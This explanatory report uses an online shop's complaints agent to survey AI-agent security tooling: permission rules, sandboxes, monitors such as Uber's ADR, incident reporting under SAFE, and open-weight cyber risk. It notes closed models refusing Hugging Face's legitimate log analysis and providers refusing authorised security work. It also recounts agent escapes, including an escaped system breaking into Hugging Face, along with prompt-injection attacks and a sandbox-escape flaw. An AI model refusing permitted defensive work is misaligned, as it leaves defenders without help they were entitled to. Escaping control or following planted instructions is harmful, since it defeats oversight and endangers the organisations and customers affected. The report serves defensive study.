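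A thief who copies the certificate and its key can use them only until the certificate expires, while a stolen password might work for years. But the certificate identifies only the program making a request, so it is still valid if the real agent follows a planted instruction.

**Permission.** In Cedar, Amazon's permissions language, the shop's rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"complaints",
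  action == Action::"changeAddress",
  resource is CustomerRecord
) when { resource.owner == context.customer };
```

The complaints agent may change an address only in the record of the customer whose case it is handling. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule.

The rule works only if the value in `context.customer` is correct, so the shop should take it from the customer's login. If the model fills it in from the text of the complaint, anyone can claim to be somebody else and pass the check. The shop's software also has to request a decision from Cedar and enforce it, preferably at the database, where the model can't skip the check.

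AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes Cedar as fast, safe and analysable. The most unusual of these is analysable, which means software can check a set of Cedar rules for all possible requests at once, while ordinary tests try only a few. The shop could use this to check whether the rules would ever let the complaints agent change a customer's bank details.

The harness sends the request to the database using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server sits in front of the database and publishes a list of tools, with the inputs each one needs. When the model outputs a request to change the address, the harness sends the server a message containing the tool's name, the customer's number and the new address. The server makes the change and returns the result.

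The protocol changed substantially in July 2026, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains. Previously, the two sides began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session number that every later message had to include. If the shop ran three copies of its server and only the first had a record of the session, a message that reached another copy would fail. Each message now carries the details a server needs to process it, so any copy can respond. Optional features have also moved out of the core protocol into extensions with their own version numbers.

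MCP does not check whether a server is trustworthy or a change is sensible. *ADR*, by Li, Hu and colleagues, reports that one marketplace listed more than 16,800 public servers by 2025. Outside companies or volunteers run many of the servers that agents use. A malicious server could expose data or let an attacker into the systems of the company using it.

**Runtime.** OpenShell limits what the agent can reach besides the customer database. NVIDIA's *About Gateways and Sandboxes* describes three sets of rules. File rules list the folders the agent may read or change. Process rules stop it from gaining administrator rights. Network rules pair each permitted destination with the program that may connect to it, and a connection must match both. If the agent downloaded a new program and tried to contact the database with it, OpenShell would refuse the connection even though the database is a permitted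 destination.

According to NVIDIA's overview, file and process rules are fixed when the sandbox starts, but operators can change the network rules while it runs. So during an incident, the shop could cut the agent off from customer records without shutting it down.

NVIDIA (2026) reasons that "an agent cannot govern itself." For this reason, by October 2026 OpenShell also had a supervisor that runs outside the sandbox, checks outgoing requests and controls access to passwords and keys. A separate policy prover checks that a set of permissions stays within a limit the organisation has chosen.

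A network rule can't block a fraudulent change of address without also blocking correct ones, because both go to the same destination. The shop needs Cedar to block only the fraudulent ones, and OpenShell to control actions that never reach Cedar, such as an attempt to upload the customer list to an unknown website.

Uber built ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response) because ordinary security software can record that a file changed but not why an agent changed it. ADR's sensor reads the files that coding agents keep on employees' computers and reconstructs each session, from the user's request through the model's reasoning to the tools it called. One model quickly screens the sessions, and a second investigates the suspicious ones. The second model can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policy.

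On Uber's own benchmark of 302 tasks, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. The best of three rival detectors caught 17 and raised 34 false alarms. The gap was smaller on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, where ADR caught all 38 attacks and the same rival caught 32, each with 3 false alarms. ADR did worst on attacks that abused permissions, the type most like a wrongful change of address, and caught one of five.

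Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is also compatible with a true rate as high as 3/260, or about 1.2 per cent, by a common rule of thumb. Uber now runs more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, so that rate would mean about 2,300 false alarms daily. Li and colleagues report that 49 per cent of the alerts that reached human reviewers in production were false, though many of those were cautious referrals of complicated sessions. Another 17 per cent were real but harmless, mostly caused by Uber's own security testers. The remaining 34 per cent were real problems, most often exposed passwords and keys.

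The sensor runs once an hour, so the kettle could be on its way to a thief before anyone reads the log. Uber had the same problem, because exposed passwords had often left the company by the time ADR found them. Uber added a simple check that scans each prompt for passwords before the agent receives it, and 206 of the 212 items the check flagged were real passwords.

**Recovery.** LangChain's LangGraph framework can save an agent's state after each step. If the shop's server crashes, the agent loads the last saved state and repeats the unfinished step. NVIDIA lists state saving among the features LangChain is strengthening for the alliance, along with automatic retries and switching to another model when one fails.

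Repeating a step is safe only if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If the crash comes after the database has changed but before LangGraph saves its progress, setting the same address again does no harm, but repeating a £40 refund would cost the shop another £40. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the payment service reject any number it has already processed.

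Saved state can also go out of date. If the customer phones to correct her address during the outage, the resumed agent could overwrite the correction with the old request, so it should reread the record before continuing. LangGraph restores only the agent's place in the task, so the shop also needs backups to undo damage to the records themselves. Another member, Veeam, offers a tool for this called Kanister.

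### Why competitors want one protocol

MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosted ten projects by October 2026. These are the three it started with and the four it added that month:

| Project | Contributor | What it provides | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | A standard connection between agents and tools | Reaching the customer database |
| AGENTS.md | OpenAI | A file of instructions for coding agents | Telling a coding agent how to test the shop's software |
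| goose | Block | A framework for building and running agents | An alternative harness |
| Agent Skills | Anthropic | A format for packaging instructions, scripts and resources | A reusable guide to handling returns |
| Open Responses | OpenAI | A common format for requests to models | Changing model provider with little new code |
| OpenEnv | Hugging Face | A common format for training environments | A practice shop with invented customers |
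| OpenSandbox | Alibaba | A standard way to start and manage sandboxes | An alternative runtime |

The other three are Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents exchange information and tasks, and two projects called Agent Router and agentgateway.

One reason to use a single protocol is that developers have fewer connectors to write. If six agent products each need to connect to 50 business systems, developers have to write 6 × 50 = 300 connectors. With a shared protocol, each product and each system needs only one connector, for a total of 56. Few customers choose an agent for its connectors, so competitors give up little by sharing them.

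OpenAI's donation of Open Responses is more surprising, because the format makes it easier for customers to leave. Deutscher (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, points out that OpenAI modelled it on its own interface. Software can move between OpenAI and any other provider that adopts the format, so OpenAI can gain customers as well as lose them. Developers who already know OpenAI's interface also have less to learn, so OpenAI would have a head start if the format became the standard, even after giving up control of it.

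Contributors say they want to share that control. In the Agentic AI Foundation's announcement (2026), Alibaba's Xiaobin Xu said of OpenSandbox that "we don't want its future to be defined by a single company".

### Testing the parts

Three of the alliance's testing tools serve different purposes. NVIDIA's Garak tests whether a model leaks data or follows planted instructions before deployment. Microsoft's PyRIT helps a company's own testers check whether simulated attackers can misuse a complete system. RAMPART, also from Microsoft, checks whether a problem the company has already found returns when the software changes.

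The shop could use all three. It might run garak on each model it is considering and PyRIT on the finished agent. If PyRIT turned up a complaint that made the agent change someone else's address, the shop would fix the permission rule and add that complaint to its RAMPART tests, which it would run after every update to the model, harness or rules. A pass would mean that the known problems were still fixed, but it wouldn't rule out new ones.

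### How the combination can fail

**The parts may be incompatible.** A client that expects MCP's old handshake can't rely on a server that supports only the July version. According to Agent Security Index's directory entry *NVIDIA OpenShell*, OpenShell 0.1.7 switched its audit logs to a newer version of a shared format in November 2026 and broke setups that read older versions. The shop's agent would keep working after such an update, but its alerts might stop. The Open Secure AI Alliance argues that portable defences remain effective as vendors and environments change, which is true only if someone keeps the versions compatible.

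ADR would fit the shop particularly badly. The open release reads sessions from coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, so the shop would probably have to write its own connection for a complaints agent. According to the setup instructions in Uber's *ADR*, the detector also needs accounts with Anthropic and OpenAI by default. A shop that chose open weights to keep customers' messages in house would then send logs of those messages to two closed-model companies. The release also leaves out ADR's prevention component and the system Uber uses to generate new test attacks.

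Other gaps come from the protocol itself. Some companies would prefer to monitor agents at a network gateway, which is easier to set up than a sensor on every computer. But Li and colleagues note that an MCP call doesn't include the user's original request or the model's reasoning. The gateway's data would show the new address but not whether the customer had asked for it. They suggest adding a field to the protocol for the missing information.

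**Several tools may cover one layer.** Capital One, Cloudflare, Visa and Wiz each told the alliance about a separate tool for finding flaws in code. Perplexity's Numbat overlaps with ADR, and OpenSandbox with OpenShell. Some duplication helps users, who can compare tools and switch if one disappoints, but it also divides the available maintainers. A company that combines overlapping tools can also leave a gap between them. For example, the team that writes the shop's network rules might assume that Cedar checks every change to a record, while the database team assumes that OpenShell does. The shop can find such gaps by attempting a forbidden change on a test record and checking that one layer blocks it and another logs it.

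**Maintainers may leave.** The licences on OpenShell and ADR let anyone copy the code and maintain it without the original company, but users would then have to find and fix flaws themselves. According to SiliconANGLE, Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said that open source projects depend largely on volunteers and asked how anyone validates what they contribute. He thought code signing might help. It shows who published a piece of code and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the code is good.

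**A shared security tool may itself have a flaw.** On 4 August 2026, NVIDIA wrote that OpenShell restricts an agent so that it "can't reach what it shouldn't". On 25 August, a public record described a flaw that could let an attacker escape OpenShell's sandbox. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) rates its severity 9.9 out of 10, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) urged users to install any necessary updates.

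A flaw like this can defeat several layers at once. Suppose 1 in 20 attacks gets past the permission rules and 1 in 20 gets out of the sandbox. If the two fail independently, 1 attack in 400 gets past both. But if the permission check runs on the same machine as the agent, an attacker who escapes the sandbox may be able to switch the check off, which could raise the figure to about 1 in 20. The shop can keep the layers more independent by running Cedar on the database's server. Cisco's DefenseClaw, which adds more controls on top of OpenShell, raises the same concern.

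Sharing also helps with repairs, because once someone finds the flaw, one fix serves every user and national agencies spread the warning. A company that had written its own sandbox might never have learned of a similar mistake. But machines running version 0.0.33 still have the flaw until their users install the fix.

### Evidence of use outside the contributing company

MCP has the best evidence of adoption. OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's direct competitors, support it, and Uber built a security system around it. Safetensors has also spread well beyond Hugging Face, and developers including NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights in the format. Companies were using SPIFFE and SPIRE to identify ordinary software before today's AI agents existed. This is good evidence that they work at scale, but weaker evidence that they work for agents, which can change their behaviour from one request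 to the next while keeping the same identity.

The evidence that organisations use OpenShell comes mostly from NVIDIA. In November, Barkley (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that hundreds of organisations had used it and that it had received tens of thousands of contributions, but did not say how many came from outside NVIDIA. On 1 December, NVIDIA named ten adopters, including IBM, Databricks and Palantir. At least half of the ten are partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance, and "adopted" could mean anything from a trial to a finished product. Okta and Cisco have built their own tools to work with OpenShell, which is stronger evidence because building them took engineering work.

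OpenShell is also still young. In the spring of 2026, NVIDIA's documentation warned that cloud gateways were not ready for teams to share. Until late October, gateways could start without a way to authenticate users. In November NVIDIA gave the project to the Linux Foundation's Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which accepted it at its entry level for early projects. Google's Agent Substrate, which suspends idle agents to free up computing power, is at the same level, and the two companies are working to connect the projects.

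ADR's usage figures all describe Uber. *ADR*, a set of conference slides by Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), shows that use grew from more than 10,000 agent sessions a day in October 2025 to more than 200,000 in 2026, and that by August the system covered 30,000 computers and other devices. This is good evidence that ADR can handle a large company's traffic. The public repository had about 1,400 stars, which people use to bookmark a project, and 42 recorded sets of changes, but neither number shows whether another company has used ADR to catch an attack.

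## Setting up neutral governance and sharing incident reports

A company that builds on OpenShell or the Model Context Protocol depends on other companies' future decisions about that technology. Suppose the online shop and four rival retailers decide to maintain a returns agent together. Each contributes some code, but before any of them relies on the result, they have to settle questions that a company working alone never faces.

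One is who owns the name and the code. If the shop registers the agent's name as its trademark, it can keep the name when it leaves. The code is less of a worry, because an open licence lets the other four keep and change the copies they have. But they should check that no member has a special right, like the one Netscape wanted for Mozilla, to turn everyone's work into a private product.

Someone also has to decide which changes to merge into the official version. A retailer that controlled merging could reject a connector to a rival's payment service and blame the quality of the code. Fees pay for lawyers, staff and servers, but if members who pay more also get more votes, the biggest retailer may end up in charge. Somebody also has to pay for fixing flaws for as long as people use the agent.

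Competition law limits what the five may discuss. They can agree on a common format for refund requests but not on delivery charges, and a joint decision to stop using one courier could count as an illegal boycott. Groups of competitors therefore usually adopt an antitrust policy, send out agendas in advance and keep minutes, so members can later prove what they discussed. The Linux Foundation has an antitrust policy for the projects it hosts.

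### What changed in September 2026

NVIDIA handed the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) followed with a press release on 14 September. According to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*, NVIDIA stepped back so that no single vendor would steer the alliance.

The Linux Foundation already helped run the alliance before the move. It was a launch partner in July, and in August it published the alliance's draft rules on incident reports. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* describes the move as formalising that role.

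Some of the change is easy to verify on the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, which carries the foundation's copyright notice and links to its trademark rules. Organisations that want to join sign up through the foundation's enrolment system. But at the time of the move, the site showed no charter, board, fees or voting rules. Applicants may receive these when they enrol, but they should ask for them before signing, because those documents determine whether NVIDIA or any other member has extra power.

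Other Linux Foundation groups give an idea of what to expect. The charter of OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, puts a governing board in charge of the organisation and a separate technical council in charge of working groups and projects. In its participation agreement, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2025) leaves technical oversight to each project's charter. The x402 Foundation's agreement lets the governing board amend the charter, but only with the Linux Foundation's approval. A sponsor with a majority on such a board could control the budget but would still need the Linux Foundation's approval to change the charter.

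The alliance may well adopt a similar structure, but the move did not automatically transfer the tools its members had contributed. NVIDIA kept OpenShell for another two months before giving it to a different part of the Linux Foundation, so users have to check who owns each tool.

### What membership costs and buys

The Agentic AI Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, has published much more about its terms.

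| | Open Secure AI Alliance, September 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | None on its website | Sets members' benefits |
| Board | No seats or names on its website | Platinum members have guaranteed seats |
| Fees | None on its website | $5,000 to $350,000 for companies already in the Linux Foundation |
| Votes | No rules on its website | Associate members have none |

The Agentic AI Foundation limits its platinum tier to eight members, at $350,000 each. Gold membership costs $200,000. Silver fees depend on the number of employees, including everyone who works for the ultimate parent company, so a small subsidiary of a large company doesn't get a discount for its size. Companies new to the Linux Foundation pay more at every level. The shop, with 60 employees, would pay $10,000 to join both foundations. Approved universities and nonprofits can become associates for free,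 but they don't get a vote or a board seat.

The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho complained about these prices on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, writing that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied with links to the fees of W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, and said that such fees mostly pay for administrators and managers. Cornejo is right that fees are normal, but Carvalho had quoted the guaranteed board seat, and salaries don't explain why the largest payers should get one.

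The foundation had 190 members in May 2026 (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026) and more than 300 by November, according to the Linux Foundation's newsletter that month (2026). Its income still depends heavily on a few large sponsors. Eight platinum members would bring in $2.8 million at the lower rate. If two of them left, the foundation would need 140 of its smallest silver members to replace the lost $700,000. Large sponsors therefore have some influence even on questions where they have no extra votes.

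### Neutral on paper

One company can control a project even when a foundation hosts it, holds its name and publishes fair rules. If NVIDIA employs nearly everyone who understands a piece of software, other members may have the right to change its direction but nobody able to do the work. Outsiders can look for this kind of control in the project's public records.

If a sponsor's employees wrote 850 of the 1,000 changes a project merged last year, that alone would prove little. A founder usually writes most of a young project, and Lerner, Pathak and Tirole found few company contributors in early versions of open source software. It would be more worrying if the employees' share were still 85 per cent two years later.

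The maintainers, the people allowed to merge changes, are a better guide. If five of the seven work for the sponsor, the sponsor can settle any dispute among them. The record of rejected changes also helps. Suppose the sponsor's employees proposed 900 changes and had 850 accepted (94 per cent), while outsiders proposed 400 and had 150 accepted (38 per cent). The outsiders' code may have been worse, but it would be worth reading some of the rejections to find out.

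Governance seats need to be counted by parent company because one company can own several members. The alliance named five organisations that drafted its incident-reporting rules: Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. A month later NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, so two of the five will be part of the same company once the purchase is complete.

NVIDIA has given only a total for OpenShell, so prospective contributors would have to work out the outsiders' share themselves. A practical test is whether the other maintainers could release an urgent security fix if all the sponsor's staff stopped work tomorrow. If they couldn't, users still depend on the sponsor, even if another organisation owns the project's name.

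### How SAFE would handle an incident

Members need a neutral body more when they share their failures as well as their code. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the alliance proposed on 4 August 2026, would collect reports of security incidents involving AI agents, look for recurring failures, and give advice based on them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE should cover open and closed systems equally and that no single vendor should control its findings.

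According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), AI "incident" had no agreed definition in mid-2025, so the draft's list of reportable events is useful in itself. Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would also have to report some near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't.

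Suppose the online shop joins SAFE and tests a new version of its agent on what it thinks is a practice copy of a courier's booking system. Someone has entered the wrong address, so the agent spends an afternoon in the real system, where it guesses a password and reads the delivery details of 300 customers. The shop finds out on a Monday. It didn't mean to test on the real system, but under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

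| Deadline | What the draft asks for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn the affected organisation | The shop phones the courier on Monday |
| 72 hours | Warn customers of a credible exposure of their data | The 300 customers hear by Thursday |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report | SAFE has the report by Friday |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | The shop explains the mix-up in public |
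| 90 days | Give an update on repairs | The shop describes its new checks |

The 72-hour limit comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and the other deadlines from Axios.

The shop would also have to preserve the evidence, which Virtualization & Cloud Review says could include prompts, tool calls, logs, configurations, passwords and keys, human approvals, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and a full timeline. Investigators would ask whether an outside company had undermined a protection the shop relied on. If a testing firm had supplied the wrong address, for instance, advice aimed only at the shop would miss the cause.

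For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking all network connections except those to approved targets. That might not have helped here, since whoever entered the wrong address could have copied it into the approved list. An independent check that the test system is isolated and an automatic stop when an agent's permitted scope is uncertain, both also suggested in the draft, fit this incident better. SAFE could publish such advice with ready-made tests, detection rules or settings that companies could install.

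The first report would stay confidential. The public would get the preliminary facts and whatever advice SAFE decided to release. But the 30-day report would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company that wanted to withhold information could probably cite one of them. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

SAFE is still a proposal, and the alliance is taking comments on it on GitHub. The alliance's website listed it as a current request for comments in early September. The draft calls for independent governance, but TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* points out that SAFE has no governance structure yet and no independent third party to hold the data. Until SAFE has both, the shop can't know who would read its report on Friday.

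### Whether companies would report honestly

The alliance followed the example of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American aviation. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system after he flew into restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and he believed he had clearance. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could have killed someone on another day.

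Accascina reported it because he had little to lose. NASA can't punish pilots and has no commercial interest in the outcome. It kept his identity secret, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity for an accidental violation. Other pilots could learn from the mistake because the database and a regular safety bulletin are open to everyone.

SAFE has the confidential reports but not the immunity. To see how much that matters, let R be what a company expects to lose by reporting an incident, L what it would lose if the incident came out some other way, and p the chance of that happening. A company that cares only about money reports when

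R < p × L

In this table, all the figures are invented, and legal protection lowers the cost of reporting.

| Event | Chance it comes out anyway (p) | Loss if it does (L) | Expected loss from silence (p × L) | Cost of reporting now (R) | Cost with legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in that the victim notices | 90% | £500,000 | £450,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 |
| Leak that nobody has noticed | 30% | £500,000 | £150,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 |
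| Near miss | 2% | £100,000 | £2,000 | £10,000 | £1,000 |

The company reports all three if it has protection, but otherwise only the break-in, which the victim already knows about. Reporting the near miss would do the company little harm, but staying silent would do even less, because nobody else is likely to find out. SAFE may therefore receive many reports of well-known incidents but few of the near misses that make the aviation system so useful.

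In a comment below Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores adds that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without the pilot's help. With AI incidents, he writes, the public knew nothing until the companies chose to speak. He cites ROME, an agent that escaped at Alibaba. The company's team first thought the firewall's warning indicated an ordinary attack, and later mentioned the episode as an anecdote in a much longer paper. Flores also doubts that legislators would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes. Accascina concedes the point but answers that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

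Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, compares the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. The comparison mixes flight recorders, which crash investigators read, with NASA's system, which collects accounts that people write voluntarily. An agent's recorder can also fail silently, as NOOA's does when its trace viewer is off. The draft could reward bad record-keeping, since a company that hardly monitors its agents will find little to report. Anyone judging members by their reports should therefore be suspicious of a company that runs many agents and never reports anything.

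The prompts and logs that a company preserves for SAFE could be used against it in court. Axios notes that the draft has no safe harbour, the kind of legal protection that would prevent this. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. But NVIDIA is one of the sponsors, and although security firms have long exchanged information about attackers, it is harder for a company to admit that its own agent was the attacker. The number of reports in the first year will be better evidence of whether companies are willing to share.

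New laws may do more than goodwill to encourage companies to share incident reports. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", and California's SB 53 requires them to report "critical safety incidents" with the most powerful models. A company that must tell a regulator loses less by also telling SAFE. These laws don't cover everything in SAFE's draft, so reporting many near misses would still be voluntary.

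Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out dangers, but it would not alone decide what is safe to publish. He also wants public institutions such as the OECD, which already runs an AI incident monitor, to help define the categories before the pilot begins. He warns that private companies and the US government shaped the internet's naming system in 1998, and that the system took until 2016 to gain international legitimacy. SAFE deals with a much narrower subject, but its first categories could be just as hard to change once companies have built software around them.

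### What closed labs share with one another

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the summer's best-known incidents, are outside the alliance, so they would not have had to report those incidents. They and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has its own arrangements for sharing safety information among developers of the most advanced models.

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing and usually proactive exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. For example, a lab might warn other developers about a new way to get around guardrails before anyone has used it for harm. Incident reporting starts with a particular event and needs clear rules on who must report what. The Forum warns that confusing the two can produce systems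 that are badly scoped, hard to enforce or damaging to cooperation.

SAFE combines them. It sets fixed deadlines and requires members to report, as a regulator might, but it presents itself as a place for learning without blame and has no published penalty for not reporting. This could work if meeting the deadlines becomes a habit among members. It could also go wrong in the way the forum describes, if lawyers treat every report as an admission and members stop exchanging ordinary warnings too.

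Sensitive information is easier to share in a small group. A lab that describes a flaw to a few direct competitors can expect similar warnings in return, and it can more easily find out who leaked the information. But the online shop, which may run the same model, learns nothing unless the forum or the lab passes the warning on. SAFE would suit the shop better because it invites companies that deploy agents and companies that supply their tools. Microsoft belongs to both groups and could pass lessons between them if the forum's confidentiality rules allow it.

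### Security work that closed labs pay for

Closed labs are more willing to share when the flaw is in software that everyone uses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all joined Akrites, the Linux Foundation effort to repair open source code. When Akrites launched in June 2026, the Linux Foundation announced a shared Security Incident Response Team and a single procedure for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

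In a coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately before making it public. The maintainers confirm the flaw and write a fix, and both sides agree on a date to publish the details. Users then get the fix at the same time as attackers learn about the flaw. Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in the software the shop uses to open customers' photos. If the finder published it immediately, anyone could attack the shop with a doctored photo before a fix existed.

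A single procedure becomes valuable when many companies scan the same code. Suppose 12 companies scan one program, and each finds the same 80 flaws plus 20 that no other company finds. The maintainers receive 1,200 reports about 320 different flaws. If the companies sent their reports to one team that removed duplicates, the maintainers would have 880 fewer to read.

Akrites' procedure also puts confidentiality first, so the response team will hold details of many unrepaired flaws, and an attacker who broke in could use them all. Members that sell security products might also gain an unfair lead if they learned of flaws before their competitors. The team therefore needs firm rules on who sees a report and when.

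Akrites invites organisations to join if they contribute engineering work or funding to open source security. Reporting a mistake to Akrites is less embarrassing than reporting one to SAFE, because the mistake is usually in code that somebody else wrote, so R in the earlier formula is close to zero.

The same companies had already funded open source security. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants, to be managed by OpenSSF and a related project, Alpha-Omega. The named donors were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind is part of Google, the money came from five corporate groups, all of which sell access to closed models. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the grants would pay for 50 engineers for one year. After that, maintainers would lose the extra support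 unless the donors gave again.

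## Weighing help to defenders against misuse of open weights

Akrites can keep a flaw secret until maintainers have fixed it. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such control, because attackers and defenders can download the same file on the same day. If the model proves dangerous, the developer can issue a warning or release a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people already have.

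### What a release adds

The risk of a release is how much more attackers could do with the model than without it. Attackers already have search engines, older open-weight models and whatever help they can get from closed ones. If the online shop published its complaints model, and that model was no better at hacking than others anyone can download, attackers would gain almost nothing. The benefit to defenders should be measured the same way, since they have older models too.

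The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks. It did slightly worse on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, where it matched a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI treats the gap as preparation time, because defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

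Kimi K3 is an example of how much one release can add. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on the same simulated network. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 also finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only closed models had done in earlier tests. An attacker who can keep trying may care more about that one success than about the average. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weaker evidence of how K3 would perform against companies with good security.

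Nobody can reverse a release, so it also matters when the developer learns about a danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks its model has a 70 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good overall and a 30 per cent chance of doing 30 units of harm.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 | −2 |
| Offer a closed model now and withdraw it after a tenth of the harm | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 | +6.1 |
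| Spend 1 unit on tests that catch every dangerous model, then release the weights if it passes | 0.7 × 10 − 1 | +6 |
| Spend 1 unit on tests that catch two in three dangerous models, then release if it passes | 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 1 | +3 |

In this example, the fact that releasing the weights can't be undone is a reason to test the model first. Without testing, release is expected to do more harm than good, but even imperfect tests are enough to reverse that. If the tests missed most dangerous models, keeping the model closed would be better.

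### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known evidence that open weights help defenders comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. An autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials.

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse its log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried closed models, but they blocked the requests because the requests contained large numbers of the intruder's real commands.

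Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With the model's help, investigators reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work", which suggests that they did some of it. The intruder was the escaped OpenAI system, so closed weights did not prevent the break-in, but the case also does not show how often criminals use open weights.

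After the incident, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". NVIDIA's broader case for open models needs more support than this incident provides, because Hugging Face might have managed with a different kind of access to a closed model.

Some labs offer such access to organisations they have vetted. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and agencies early use of its Mythos Preview model to secure their own systems. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, reports that these participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its most capable models for this work. If Hugging Face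 had arranged such access in advance, a closed model might have analysed the whole log, though the credentials would probably have gone to the provider.

Vetting doesn't always prevent refusals. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that commercial providers regularly refuse legitimate security work, including analysis of live attack tools, even when the customer has a contract and written authorisation. This is a practitioner's account without figures, but it matches what happened to Hugging Face.

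Access can also disappear for political reasons. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, then lifted them around the start of July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile, and Fortune (2026) reported that the episode made customers, especially in Europe, doubt whether they could rely on American closed models for essential work. A defender who has already downloaded a model doesn't face this risk.

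Most organisations, however, lack the hardware to copy Hugging Face's solution. Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA had published, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Even when compressed to four bits (half a byte) per weight, a model with 700 billion weights takes up 350 gigabytes, about 11 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte desktop graphics card.

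The running cost is a smaller problem. If each of the 17,000 records were 1,000 tokens long and the agents read each one three times, they would process 51 million tokens. AISI estimated a price of about $46 per 100 million tokens for GLM-5.2, so this would cost about $23. The online shop could rent suitable machines by the hour or hire a security firm that already runs an open model. It would have to trust another company with its logs, but it would avoid the closed labs' guardrails. Small organisations may therefore benefit from open weights mostly through the firms they hire.

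### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of companies, many with commercial reasons to sign, published an open letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single provider. It also asks for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

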